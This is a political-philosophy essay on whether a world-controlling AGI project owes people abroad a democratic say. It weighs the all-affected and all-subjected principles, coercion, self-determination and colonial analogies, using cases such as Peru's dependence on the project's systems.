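Saunders-Hastings and Reich think it likely that the foundation's work does far more good than harm, but they object that the funders themselves decided which effects they had to answer for. An AGI project would have the same freedom. Giving everyone's interests equal weight would not limit it very much, because someone would still have to decide what counts as an interest, how to compare a longer life with a traditional one, and which side effects to measure.

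They also argue that excluding people from a decision is especially disrespectful when you claim to make it for their benefit. They say most liberals set a higher standard for influencing someone for her own good than for affecting her as a side effect of one's own business. If they are right, the promise to serve everybody strengthens outsiders' claim to a say.

Oddly, this implies that a project that openly pursued profit would owe outsiders less on this ground than one that tried to help them, though the profit-seeking project would still have to answer for any harm it did. The argument concerns how donors give and who controls the money afterwards, and it leaves them free to decide whether and where to give.

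### When nobody can check the promise

If a university turns down a job candidate because of her race, she can sue. She can apply to other universities or go into another line of work. She can often find out who got the job and compare that person's record with her own. If she lives in a democracy, she can also vote for the legislators who write employment law. These options make it easy to agree that she needs no vote on the hiring committee.

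Outsiders to a controlling AGI project might have no court that could make the project obey, no rival offering a comparable system, and nowhere to go that its decisions didn't reach. They could read the published alignment target, but they would have to take the project's word that it had trained the system on that target and hadn't changed it since. Bargaining might not help much either. Fung and Gray, summarising work by Thomas Christiano, note that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power, because its alternatives are worse. For example, a country that desperately needed the project's medicines would have little to threaten it with.

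Miller's side could accept all this and propose supplying the missing checks. Stilz thinks that something outside global decision-makers should force them to take people's interests into account, but she expects international courts and regulators to do this at least as well as a global democracy. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that inequality alone can explain what seems wrong in some cases where decisions affect people who have no say in them. France and Germany affect each other constantly, for instance, yet few people think the French should vote in German elections, perhaps because each country can respond to the other. On this view, helping other countries build their own AGI might be a sufficient remedy.

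These proposals are reasonable, but they need someone who can enforce them against the project. If the project pays for a court, picks its judges and can ignore its rulings, the court gives outsiders little more than the original promise did. If somebody else picks the judges, we have to decide who, and the boundary problem arises again for the court. So Miller's objection seems to hold only in a weaker form. Outsiders may not be owed a vote on each decision if an independent body can hold the project to fair treatment, but then they are owed a share of control over that body.

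Saunders-Hastings and Reich reach a similar conclusion about private organisations. They think that in a just world it might be enough for people to have a say over the laws that regulate such organisations, but that where people lack that say, the duty to include them can pass to the organisation itself. An AGI project that no outside law could control would be an extreme case of people lacking that say.

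Laura Valentini's experience suggests that having no escape matters less than this makes it sound. As an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the US presidential election. In *Who Should Decide* she says that she could escape Brexit by moving, and later did, but that she doubted anyone in the world could escape the Trump presidency. Even so, her exclusion from the referendum troubled her considerably more. She says this was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the US president would be unworkable. She also felt that Britain was changing the terms on which she had moved there.

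This is one person's reaction, and Valentini treats it as provisional. Still, it suggests that being unable to escape a decision isn't enough to entitle someone to a vote in it. But infeasibility excuses the project only from arrangements it can't provide. A project that could automate most of the economy could surely organise a consultation, and perhaps an election.

### Between consideration and a vote

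Fung and Gray distinguish active forms of influence, such as voting, speaking at a council or joining a protest, from passive ones, such as a law that requires decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. The options for outsiders to an AGI project could be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, although a veto is stronger than a vote in some ways and weaker in others.

| Form | What outsiders could do | What the project could still do |
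|---|---|---|
| Duty to review effects | Read the review, if the project publishes it | Choose which effects to count |
| Consultation | Give their views before the decision | Ignore them |
| Right to reasons | Demand an answer to their objections | Give a bad answer and go ahead |
| Appeal | Ask an independent body to overturn a decision | Act before the body rules |
| Veto | Block a decision | Keep its existing policy |
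| Vote | Help choose between the options | Win, if it has enough votes on its side |

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren argues that people should have a stronger claim to inclusion the more a decision affects two of their essential interests: self-development (developing one's abilities) and self-determination (governing one's own life, alone and with others). He doesn't want to give extra votes to people with more at stake, because the public sees equal votes as recognition of everyone's equal worth. He would keep votes equal and add other powers that people can use when an issue matters to them.

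Consultation works best when the people affected know details that the decision-makers don't. Warren's examples include parent-teacher associations and a Canadian health authority that set up a group for patients with complex diabetes. An AGI project could similarly consult people about where to build a data centre or how to deliver a new drug. AI companies have already run some public consultations. Warren warns that open consultations tend to favour well-organised groups and permanent lobbyists. When the people affected are poorly organised, he prefers to choose participants by near-random selection.

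The right to go to court suits people with a definite legal claim that the majority ignores. Warren points out that the elected branches of the US government left civil rights unaddressed for about a century after the post-Civil War constitutional amendments. When progress came, activists had used protest and public argument as well as the courts. For problems that cross a border, he cites single-task bodies such as the joint US-Canadian commission on the Great Lakes. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* also argues that the form of inclusion, and who gets it, should vary between institutions.

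Appeals are most useful when a decision can be reversed. If the project released its model weights or disarmed a country, winning an appeal a year later would help very little, so outsiders would need the power to veto such decisions beforehand. But vetoes are hard to share widely. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one, and each had a 99% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would pass only about 14% of the time. A veto also couldn't make the project act, for example by sharing a cure.

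The alignment target affects both of Warren's essential interests, and it might be very hard to change later. Consultation and a right to be given reasons look too weak for such a decision, and if every country had a veto, the project would probably keep whatever target it started with. A shared vote is therefore more plausible for the target than for almost any other decision the project would make.

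Warren says that these powers almost always depend on a working liberal-democratic state to guarantee the rights to speak, organise and sue. The project might not have to listen to outsiders even if their own states guaranteed those rights.

A vote also wouldn't protect outsiders from a bad set of options. In *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, Carens (2024) argues that who decides immigration policy matters less than which decisions are morally acceptable. Some people would let rich countries give temporary foreign workers fewer rights in exchange for admitting more of them, and many workers might agree to this. Carens thinks their agreement wouldn't make it acceptable, because "Desperate people will agree to almost anything." An AGI project could offer a poor country cures for its main diseases in exchange for control of its laws, and the country might vote to accept. If Carens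 is right, the project should not be allowed to make that offer.

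## Would people abroad be subject to the project or only affected by it?

The leaders of a controlling AGI project could admit that it affects everyone on Earth and still say that it governs only its own members. Many democratic theorists would take this argument seriously. Miller thinks that people whose interests are at stake are usually entitled only to due consideration, but he accepts that people who are subject to a decision-making body have a claim to take part in its decisions. The latter view is the all-subjected principle, the main rival of the all-affected principle.

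In 1970 Dahl thought the all-affected principle was the best available, but in 1989 he wrote that the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association", as Miller quotes him in Bowman's collection. He excepted people who are just passing through and people who have proved incapable of caring for themselves. The underlying idea, familiar from Rousseau and Kant, is that free people must give laws to themselves, so the people who make the rules should be the same people who have to follow them. Miller adds that living under a government's laws carries a risk of domination, and that being able to speak and vote on those laws gives people some protection against it.

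As Miller reports, the political theorist Ludvig Beckman pointed out in *The Subjects of Collectively Binding Decisions* (2014) that being "subject to" a decision is ambiguous. It can mean that the law places a duty on you, or that institutions can enforce the law against you. Inside a state the two usually go together, but with an AGI project there could easily be one without the other. The host nation's parliament might forbid Brazilians to train large AI models but have no means of stopping them. Or the project might be able to shut down any data centre in Brazil without anyone having passed a law about it.

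### Why its defenders expect a smaller electorate

Dahl's friend in Latin America, who half seriously wanted his people to vote in US elections, shows the appeal of the all-subjected principle. American politics affected him a great deal, but American law mostly didn't bind him. If only people subject to a country's laws get a vote, he has no claim to one, and the electorate looks much like those of existing democracies. The principle is often worded in a way that encourages this expectation. Claudio López-Guerra's version, quoted in Andrić (2020), covers people who "live permanently" under a polity's laws and binding decisions, which would exclude nearly everybody abroad.

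Defenders of the all-subjected principle see this fit with existing practice as a major advantage, because the all-affected principle seems to include far too many people. Goodin suspects that some of them favor the all-subjected principle only because of this fit. In his experience, people tend to withdraw their support when they hear that it would also greatly enlarge the electorate.

### A Swedish law against betting websites

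Goodin and Arrhenius argue in Bowman's collection that the electorate may not be small. They imagine Sweden considering a law against online betting sites. If the law bans only people living in Sweden from running one, an Australian seems to have no claim to vote on it, but if it bans anyone in the world from doing so, it purports to bind everyone, so everyone should get a vote. Real laws sometimes have this form. States have traditionally claimed the right to try pirates of any nationality, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists.

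A law about people living in Sweden has a condition about jurisdiction (*J*: you live in Sweden) and a condition about its content (*C*: you run a betting site). Suppose it requires anyone who meets both to close the site (*D*), and let *O* mean "has a legal duty to make it the case that". Even this law could then have any of three logical forms, and each gives a different electorate.

| Reading | Logical form | Who has a duty, and so a vote |
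|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | If *J* and *C*, then *O*(*D*) | People in Sweden who run betting sites |
| Wide scope | *O*(if *J* and *C*, then *D*) | Everyone in the world |
| Mixed scope | If *J*, then *O*(if *C*, then *D*) | Everyone in Sweden |

On the wide reading, the Australian has a duty under Swedish law too, and she complies with it by staying in Australia. Theorists who have noticed this reading mostly reject it, because it would give everyone in the world a vote on every country's traffic laws.

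The narrow reading has the opposite fault. It would let only polluters vote on a pollution law, excluding the people who drink the water. Only women would have had a vote on Saudi Arabia's former ban on women driving. That may sound attractive, but the same rule would have given only resident foreigners a vote on the British law that made foreigners register with the police.

The mixed reading comes closest to what democracies do now. Goodin and Arrhenius object that its defenders have no independent reason for treating the two conditions differently, and that they read jurisdiction narrowly because this produces the familiar electorate, which the principle was supposed to justify. The mixed reading can also give people a vote for the wrong reason. A Bavarian who eats sausages would have a say in the rules for making them because she might become a sausage maker, not because a badly made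 sausage might poison her.

Most laws stay in force until someone repeals them, so a person who is not subject to a law today could become subject to it later. A Swede who runs no betting site today could open one next year. An Australian could do the same, but would have to move to Sweden first. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that being subject to a law is a matter of degree, and that some people abroad are closer to it than others. The Australian arguably has a weaker complaint about the law because they could avoid it by not moving, just as someone who builds a house beside an existing factory has a weaker complaint about the fumes. People could not avoid a worldwide AGI project by staying where they are.

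### Laws that shape a life

Miller thinks most of this is irrelevant. Before Goodin wrote about it, few people outside the United States knew that American prosecutors could in theory charge them with crimes they had no intention of committing, and this liability hardly changes how anyone lives. In Miller's view, subjection entitles a person to a vote when it shapes their life by opening and protecting some options and closing off others. Normally this means having to obey many laws backed by the threat of force.

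Miller had earlier suggested that outsiders might have a claim to vote if a state applied a significant portion of its laws to them. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that counting laws is no use, because a legislature can put the same duties into one long act or fifty short ones. A few laws can also matter more than all the rest. If a host nation had 2,000 statutes and applied only one of them abroad, foreigners would be subject to 0.05% of its laws. But if that statute forbade every other country to build advanced AI, it might change their future more than the other 1,999 combined. Anyone who weighs laws this way, however, is judging subjection by the laws' effects. Goodin and Arrhenius therefore suspect that the all-subjected principle is best understood as a special, perhaps very important, case of the all-affected principle.

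Miller proposes another remedy, in which a state stops making laws for people outside its borders and makes reciprocal arrangements with other states instead, except where it needs to defend itself, for instance against an imminent terrorist attack. This is a sensible way to deal with drug trafficking, but it would restrain an AGI project less. The project would surely describe stopping a rival superintelligence as self-defence, and that description might be correct.

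### Does a border coerce the people it keeps out?

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, takes the all-subjected principle further than most. He starts from the premise that a state must democratically justify its use of coercion to everyone it subjects to coercion. He argues that border controls, with their guards, fences, prisons and deportations, coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners are owed a part in deciding how the border works, or at least who gets to control it. He deliberately avoids the all-affected principle, though it would have led him to the same conclusion more easily.

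Coercion matters on this account because it subjects one person to another's will. Abizadeh imagines a contented slave whose enlightened master allows him plenty of good options. The slave has no wish to leave, but he still lacks independence because the master would have him beaten if he tried.

Abizadeh counts people as subject to a border even if they never try to cross it. Guards stop some Mexicans and Zambians who try to enter the United States. Others stay away for fear of punishment, cross illegally, or have never wanted to go. He argues that American border law coerces all of them, in the sense that it authorizes force against them if they try to enter without permission. A law against murder likewise applies to people who would never kill anyone.

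In his view, people for whom entry to the United States has little value would have the weakest rights to take part in deciding American immigration policy, and people who need entry to have a decent range of options would have much stronger ones. Citizens might well have the strongest. He doesn't conclude that the world should settle the policy by majority vote. His principle starts from coercion but distributes influence partly by what people have at stake.

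Miller answered in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls only prevent foreigners from doing something, without coercing them, and so give them no democratic entitlement. On his account, coercion makes people do a particular thing, while prevention closes off one option and leaves them others, which can restrict their freedom without undermining their autonomy. In one of his examples, as Abizadeh retells it, Jane tells Peter she will go with him to any restaurant except a certain Thai one. Peter has lost an option, but nobody would say Jane had violated his autonomy.

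*Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he eats at the Thai restaurant. She is now clearly coercing him, even though he can still go to all the others, and border guards are more like this Jane than the original. Abizadeh adds that laws against murder, theft and trespass are also preventive. If preventive laws needed no democratic justification, citizens would have no democratic claim to a say in much of their own criminal law.

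This argument looks close to decisive against Miller's distinction as a general test, but it has a drawback. If a threat of force against anyone who might one day come near counts as coercion, then every country's trespass law coerces all of humanity, and the all-subjected electorate is about as large as the one Goodin wanted. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, avoids this by limiting the claim to people who are subject to coercion involuntarily and indefinitely, which would leave out tourists and most people who never approach a border.

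Abizadeh and Miller's disagreement about borders matters less for an AGI project. According to Abizadeh, Miller accepts that even preventive threats need democratic justification if they leave people without an adequate range of worthwhile options. And if the project controlled the world, people abroad would be under its power involuntarily and indefinitely.

### Four things a project might do

A project could exercise power over people abroad in very different ways. It could forbid them to train frontier AI, meaning systems as capable as the best in existence, or cut non-compliant countries off from trade in AI. Both measures come from a proposal for an AGI project. A project could also write the rules that AI systems follow in foreign hospitals and ministries, or disable another state's weapons.

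| Act | Are outsiders legally bound? | Are they coerced? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding frontier training | Yes, if the ban claims worldwide force | Would-be developers are; on Abizadeh's view everyone is |
| Cutting off AI trade | No | Only if they can't manage without it |
| Setting the rules for AI in hospitals and ministries | Not formally | In effect, if their government can't change or replace the system |
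| Disabling weapons | No | Not on most definitions, unless the project uses threats |

The training ban is the closest to the Swedish betting law. The host nation might make it a crime for anyone anywhere to train a model above a certain size. Its authority to bind foreigners is doubtful, and Goodin and Arrhenius allow that such a law may only purport to bind them. They call it presumptuous to claim authority over such people, and doubly presumptuous to do so without giving them a vote. An ordinary state could do little about a foreign laboratory that ignored the ban, but a controlling project could monitor data centres everywhere and disable any that broke it. Abizadeh calls this kind of constant surveillance by agents ready to use force "invigilation", and he thinks it coerces people even when the order behind it is secret.

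Engineers who wanted to build a rival system would then be both bound and coerced. The case of a nurse in Peru is less clear. On Abizadeh's account she is subject to the ban, like the Zambian who never wanted to see America. On Miller's account she probably isn't, because she would never have trained a frontier model anyway. She might still lose a great deal if nobody in Peru can build a system that suits Peruvian hospitals, but that would make her affected by the ban rather than subject to it, like the Bavarian who only eats the sausages. A narrow reading would therefore deny a vote to the millions who might have used such a model, while giving one to the few people who could train it.

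If the ban exempted the project itself, host citizens would also be voting on a law that applied only to foreigners. Goodin and Arrhenius mention an extreme case, apartheid South Africa, where only non-black people could vote on laws that governed only black people. They think we are right to balk at this. The circumstances of an AGI ban would be very different, but a defender of the all-subjected principle would have to object to it on the same ground.

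Cutting off trade looks more like Jane's original refusal to go to dinner. The law binds the host nation's exporters and puts no duty on the country that loses the goods. If that country could buy something nearly as good elsewhere, its people would be affected by the project but not subject to it. But if its hospitals, banks and power stations had come to depend on the project's systems, the threat to withdraw them might leave people without an adequate range of options. Abizadeh and Miller agree that this calls for democratic justification. An embargo that was once hard bargaining could therefore become coercion as the country grows more dependent.

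The threatened country's parliament would probably give in and pass whatever law the project wanted. Its citizens would then be legally bound by a law their own representatives had voted on, so the all-subjected principle would be formally satisfied. Any test based only on whose legislature enacted a rule has this weakness.

Rules for AI systems in foreign hospitals and ministries are harder to classify. Suppose Peru uses the project's systems to decide which patients to treat first and who qualifies for a pension. The alignment target governs how the systems behave and contains no instructions for Peruvians. Still, a widow who needs her pension must provide whatever evidence the system requires or go without, just as she would if a clerk were applying a rulebook.

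Beckman's own chapter in Bowman's collection doesn't require law to come from a state. For democratic purposes, he argues, laws are the rules of conduct in an institutionalised system, where some agent has authority over the rules and further rules govern how to make and revise them. He imagines guests at a dinner party who discover that they follow conflicting standards of etiquette. As long as etiquette is just custom, nobody decides it, so nobody can claim a vote. Once the guests set up a procedure for deciding it, everyone who has to follow the result has a claim to take part. An alignment target that a board adopts, interprets and amends fits most of his definition, except that it regulates the conduct of machines, while the widow only has to live with what they do.

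Miller's idea of a rule that shapes a life by opening some options and closing others fits the widow fairly well, and better than it fits the nurse under the training ban. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) would include the widow for another reason. It argues that democracy should regulate social power, the ability that shared beliefs give some people to make others do what they otherwise would not, with or without coercion. If Peruvian officials and patients accept the system's answer as final, its designers have roughly this kind of power.

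Whether the widow is subject to the project depends largely on whether Peru's government can change the rules or buy another system. If it can, she is living under a choice made by her own government, which she can vote against. Signing a contract doesn't normally give anyone a vote in the other party's country, and Goodin and Arrhenius give the example of an Australian author whose contract with a British publisher puts her under English law. If Peru has no real alternative, the project is making rules for the Peruvian state from outside, and it is hard to see why the widow should count as merely affected.

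Disabling another state's weapons would be the gravest of the four acts, and the all-subjected principle handles it least well. If the project secretly sabotaged a country's missiles, it would pass no law and make no threat, so nobody would acquire a duty. Abizadeh treats physical force as coercive when it acts on people's bodies or restricts where they can move, and disabling a missile does neither. He leaves open whether other pre-emptive acts could count. So on most definitions, the country's population would be only affected by the project, not subject to it. But if the project demanded that the country dismantle the same missiles or face attack, it would be compelling a particular action, which even Miller counts as coercion. It would be odd if a project could avoid owing people a vote by choosing sabotage over an ultimatum.

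Goodin and Arrhenius object more generally that governments can go to war, leave treaties and close borders without passing a law, and that people presumably ought to have democratic control over those decisions too. A defender of the all-subjected principle could reply that domination is what matters, and Abizadeh says his idea of independence is close to the republican ideal of freedom from domination. A disarmed country would be at the project's mercy even if the project never took advantage of it. This reply would include the country's population, but perhaps only after the sabotage, when the decision they most needed to influence had already gone against them.

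### What happens as the project's power grows

A company that merely led the AI industry would affect billions of people but could coerce very few of them. As its lead grew, the all-affected and all-subjected principles would include more of the same people. The company could enforce bans it had been unable to enforce before. Countries would find it harder to refuse its terms as they ran out of other suppliers, and harder to resist its demands once it could disarm them. If it ended up controlling the world as Forethought describes, nearly every adult alive would be subject to it, even by Miller's standard. The all-subjected principle would then give the host nation no better claim to choose the alignment target alone than the all-affected principle does.

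The two principles could still conflict over particular decisions. Suppose the project discovers a cure for malaria and doesn't share it with other countries. It places no duty on anyone abroad and uses no force, but people there who die of malaria are affected about as badly as anyone can be. The all-affected principle gives them a claim to a say in that decision, while the all-subjected principle does so only if the project already rules them in other ways and a vote covers everything the project does, as it covers everything the government does in most democracies.

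The all-affected and all-subjected principles could also differ on timing. The project would make many of its important choices early, while it was still building its system and governed nobody. The all-affected principle can take account of likely later effects, and the all-subjected principle might likewise take account of likely later subjection, if its defenders accept a comparison with a case that Goodin and Arrhenius discuss. American men must register for possible military service at 18. A boy of 17 does not yet have that duty, but he will within a year without doing anything, so he seems to have a better claim to vote on it than an Australian who would first have to move to the United States. Outsiders would resemble the 17-year-old if the project was clearly on course to control the world. If its success was only a remote possibility, their claim would be much weaker, as Arrhenius's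 version of the all-affected principle also implies.

### Who authorised the company?

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that if AI governance is to be democratic, the people AI affects should decide its goals collectively. This standard is a form of the all-affected principle. They take it from earlier democratic theory and don't defend it against the all-subjected principle in this short article.

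They object that participants in the existing debate judge proposals mostly by results, such as preventing bias or existential catastrophe, or raising productivity. This approach treats governance as carrying out an agenda and ignores who set it.

In other areas of world politics, some theorists have hoped that charities, advocacy groups and social movements could make up for the lack of global elections by speaking for citizens and monitoring those in power. Erman and Furendal are less hopeful about AI, because the most prominent private organisations in that field are the companies that build it. These companies have epistemic authority, since people trust their judgement about what AI can do, and market authority, since their investments influence economic and political decisions. Neither kind of authority gives them the right to decide for other people. To have that right, they would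 have to be what Erman and Furendal call democratic agents, which requires authorisation. This authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when national governments appoint members of the European Commission.

Nobody has authorised the technology companies in either way, so they represent only themselves when governments invite them into talks on regulation. Even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would not be a democratic agent, because its authority would not come from those citizens. This seems right, and it holds whether people abroad are subject to the project or only affected by it.

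Erman and Furendal allow that companies could be "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability, if they aren't just trying to win consumers' trust. They also accept that expert advice from companies could make regulation better, though not more democratic. States can also delegate authority to private bodies, as they did when the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Such mandates typically go to organisations with moral authority, so Erman and Furendal think technology companies' prospects of receiving one are bleak.

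That is a judgement about what states are likely to do, and it doesn't rule out a treaty that gave an AGI project a mandate. But governments can pass on only the authority their own people have given them, and countries that stayed out of the treaty would not have authorised the project. Similarly, an elected host government that took over a company's project would have a mandate only from its own citizens.

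## What would excluded peoples lose if they kept their own governments?

A controlling AGI project might leave every foreign government in place. Peru, for instance, would keep its constitution, its elections and its seat at the United Nations. Peruvians would have no vote on the alignment target but could still vote at home, so the project's leaders might think Peruvians had lost very little.

The all-affected and all-subjected principles concern whether each individual has a say. Self-determination is a people's control over its own political, economic and cultural life. Either can exist without the other. If all eight billion people voted on every question, each Peruvian would have a say but Peru would control nothing. Under a general who ruled without foreign help, Peru might control a good deal while most Peruvians had no say. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*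 combines the two ideas, defining democracy as the self-determination of one or more collectives on terms that include their individual members.

### What the law protects

Respect for the self-determination of peoples appears in Article 1 of the UN Charter. In a 1960 resolution on colonial independence, the General Assembly declared that all peoples have "an inalienable right to complete freedom" (quoted in Ypi, *What's Wrong with Colonialism*). The two human rights covenants of 1966 share a first article, under which all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development.

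The Charter binds the UN's member states, and each covenant binds the states that have ratified it. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both covenants contain the same first article, so it would bind either country as host. The 1960 declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated it in 2019 as a statement of customary law. A private company would have no direct duty under the Charter or the covenants, so outsiders would have to rely on its host nation to restrain it.

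The law on self-determination is clearest about colonies. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, lists several open questions: what makes a group a people, whether self-determination requires democracy, how it fits with the territorial integrity of states, and whether it covers minorities inside a state as well as overseas dependencies. None of this settles whether a country can lose its self-determination to a foreign AI supplier.

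The closest precedent may be the principle that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. According to Ypi, the principle emerged partly from disputes over whether newly independent states could reject contracts that their colonial rulers had signed. Peru would find it harder to justify rejecting the contract if its own elected government had signed it.

### A country that keeps its elections

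Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, expect that if AGI is better than people at governing, governments will be strongly tempted to hand that work over to it. Their examples include criminal justice, elections, and running the agencies that oversee the economy, healthcare and transport.

Suppose Peru adopts the project's systems because they work well and its neighbours already use them. Ten years later, Peru's banks, army, hospitals and ministries all run on them, and a board abroad writes the systems' rules and can change them.

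| Matter | What Peru's parliament can still decide | What the board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Tax rates and the budget | How the banks' systems judge who gets a loan |
| Health | Spending, and who is entitled to treatment | How the systems diagnose and rank patients |
| Crime | Which acts are crimes, and the penalties | Which suspects and evidence the systems flag |
| Defence | Military spending, and whether to declare war | Which orders the weapons will carry out |
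| Schools | Languages, curriculum and holidays | Which subjects the tutoring systems will discuss |
| Constitution | The voting system and terms of office | Whether the systems obey a government that the board considers unlawful |

Peru's voters could still replace a conservative government with a socialist one and notice the difference in their taxes and pensions. But parliament's decisions would take effect only as far as the project's systems carried them out. If parliament passed a law requiring hospitals to treat children first, and the project's board had ruled out ranking patients by age, the law would have no effect.

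Peru already depends on foreign software and imported weapons, but a spreadsheet will calculate any pension formula that parliament enacts. An AGI system might not do so if its supplier's values took priority over Peru's instructions, and Peru could not switch if there were no rival system.

Cancelling the contract would also get harder with time, because after ten years many of the officials who knew how to run the pension office would have retired. Lazar and Pascal think it is a mistake to automate a task and then rely on people to step in at critical moments. They also expect governments to let AGI carry out tasks at first, and later choose which tasks to pursue. If that happened in Peru, some of the entries in the middle column would move to the right without parliament ever voting to give them up.

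The project could consult Peruvians, but Lazar and Pascal argue that democratic input is different from democratic control, because whoever accepts the input also sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome.

### Interference and domination

Whether Peru has lost its self-determination in this example depends on what self-determination is. In *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguishes two conceptions and calls the standard one non-interference. On this view, a people is self-determining if it controls a sphere over which nobody else has authority and outsiders keep out of its decisions. Peru has then lost no self-determination until the project intervenes, for example by switching off a hospital system to punish Peru for a law the project dislikes. Peru chose the systems, and its parliament is still the only body that can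 make Peruvian law.

This reading is attractive because it gives a clear test and lets countries trade and make binding agreements without giving up their independence. Young objects that it assumes peoples can be separate, when they live close together and constantly affect one another. A stronger people can dominate a weaker one without giving it orders, by setting the conditions under which the weaker one has to act. She thinks the United States arguably dominates Mexico in this way, though it seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal affairs.

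Young prefers to understand self-determination as non-domination, an idea the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed at length. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. He thinks multinational corporations, as well as other states, can dominate a people. On this view, Peru loses its self-determination as soon as the project can intervene at will.

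This power would let the project get policies it wanted without interfering with Peru, because parliament would drop bills that might provoke it. Suppose parliament considers a tax on the project that would raise 0.3% of national income. The project makes no threats, but members think there is a 2% chance that it would respond by withdrawing its systems, which would cost Peru 30% of a year's income. The expected loss is 0.6% of national income, twice what the tax would raise, so they drop the bill.

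One objection to the non-domination reading is that strong countries have always been able to hurt weak ones. If Mexico lives under domination today, perhaps Peru does too, and a controlling AGI project would only replace one dominant power with another. This objection has some force, and it suggests treating domination as a matter of degree. A country with several possible allies and suppliers can discourage any one of them from interfering by threatening to turn to the others. Peru could not do this if the project controlled the world, because it would have no alternative to the project.

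### What was wrong with benevolent colonial rule

A contract for hospital software involves nothing like the atrocities that colonial governments committed. In King Leopold's Congo Free State, as Stilz recounts, officials held families hostage until the men had collected their quota of rubber, and up to half the population died. The reformers who wanted to make colonial rule humane without ending it are a more useful comparison. Under the Mandate System, which the League of Nations set up in 1919, colonial powers were supposed to rule in the interest of native populations. They had to report annually to a commission, often staffed by former colonial administrators, that investigated and publicised abuses.

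Stilz asks us to imagine a reformed colony that was reasonably successful. If colonial rule was wrong only because it was unjust or brutal, the people of this colony had no claim to independence. She thinks most of us will reject this conclusion, because people have an interest in making their institutions as well as in benefiting from them. She gives the example of a university department choosing a new colleague. She would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even if he appointed the candidate she preferred.

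On Stilz's account, citizens sustain a state together by obeying its laws, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with officials, and this shared project is valuable if the state protects basic rights and most citizens willingly affirm it. The AGI project's systems might give Peru a better pension policy than its parliament would have written. In Stilz's view, Peruvians would still have lost something, because the policy would no longer be their own work.

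How much excluded peoples lost would depend partly on their attitudes. Stilz quotes Albert Einstein comparing his allegiance to a government to his relationship with a life insurance company, and she concedes that objections to reformed imperial rule would be much weaker if most people felt the same way. People can also come to accept a political connection that began by force. American planters overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, but Hawaiians later voted overwhelmingly for statehood, on a ballot that did not offer independence. Stilz thinks this vote superseded any reason to restore independence. Peruvians might likewise become happy with the project. But Stilz counts people's approval only if they give it free from fear and manipulation, and that would be hard to know if their schools and news also ran on the project's systems.

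Ypi's explanation depends less on how people feel. She thinks colonialism was wrong because it created and upheld a political association that denied some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. She imagines parents who force their child into a bad marriage, regret it, and then force the child out of it and into a better one. The child had no say in either marriage. Similarly, governing a people well doesn't make it acceptable to impose a political association on them, though Ypi allows that the benefits might sometimes outweigh the wrong.

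Nobody forced Peru to sign in the example, which is the most important difference from colonial rule. Ypi requires consent, but she doesn't think a signature always proves it. She writes that many colonial treaties were signed after Europeans had introduced goods that the other side then depended on, such as alcohol, or guns that set off arms races between neighbouring tribes. If Peru bought the project's defence systems mainly because a neighbour had them, its position would be somewhat similar. If it had signed early, with good alternatives and full information, the comparison would be much weaker. Even then, Peru would have a complaint if the board could later rewrite the terms alone, because Ypi's standard applies to how an association continues as well as to how it starts.

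### Would a promise to respect sovereignty be enough?

In the note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving countries outside the project major benefits and "credible reassurances" that the project won't violate their sovereignty later. They recommend this partly for safety, because a country that fears a world government might steal the model weights, cut corners on its own AI or attack the project.

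On the non-interference reading, Peru keeps its self-determination as long as the project keeps its promise. If the project gets a new board every four years, and each board has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, the promise has about a 77% chance of lasting twenty years and a 28% chance of lasting a century. MacAskill and Hadshar also want the project's first governing arrangement to be temporary, with its members renegotiating it after a fixed number of years. That may be wise, but it means that people who did not make the promise would have to keep it.

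On the non-domination reading, a revocable promise fails even if every board keeps it, because Peru's independence still depends on the board's goodwill. Members of Peru's parliament can't know that the board will never use its power, and the abandoned tax shows how they might adjust to the possibility, so the power can matter even if it is never used. A promise would help more if treaties and technical safeguards prevented the project from taking it back.

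The project could also keep its promise and still disappoint Peru, if the project decided what "sovereignty" meant. Ypi describes the Treaty of Waitangi between the British Crown and Maori chiefs, which led to the annexation of New Zealand. In the English text the chiefs ceded all their powers of sovereignty, but in the Maori text they gave up "the government over their land" and kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which Ypi thinks is close to what we now call sovereignty. Peru might similarly understand the promise to cover its hospitals and banks, while the board took it to mean only that the project would not invade.

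### Why a world electorate would not restore the loss

Perhaps Peruvians should have a vote in whatever body controls the AGI. In *Republican International Relations*, Wood goes further and argues that non-domination between countries requires us to work towards a global state. He rejects the alternative of "reciprocal power", in which countries are strong enough to hold one another in check, as morally and practically problematic. A controlling AGI project would already have ended reciprocal power, so a democratic global state might look like the natural remedy.

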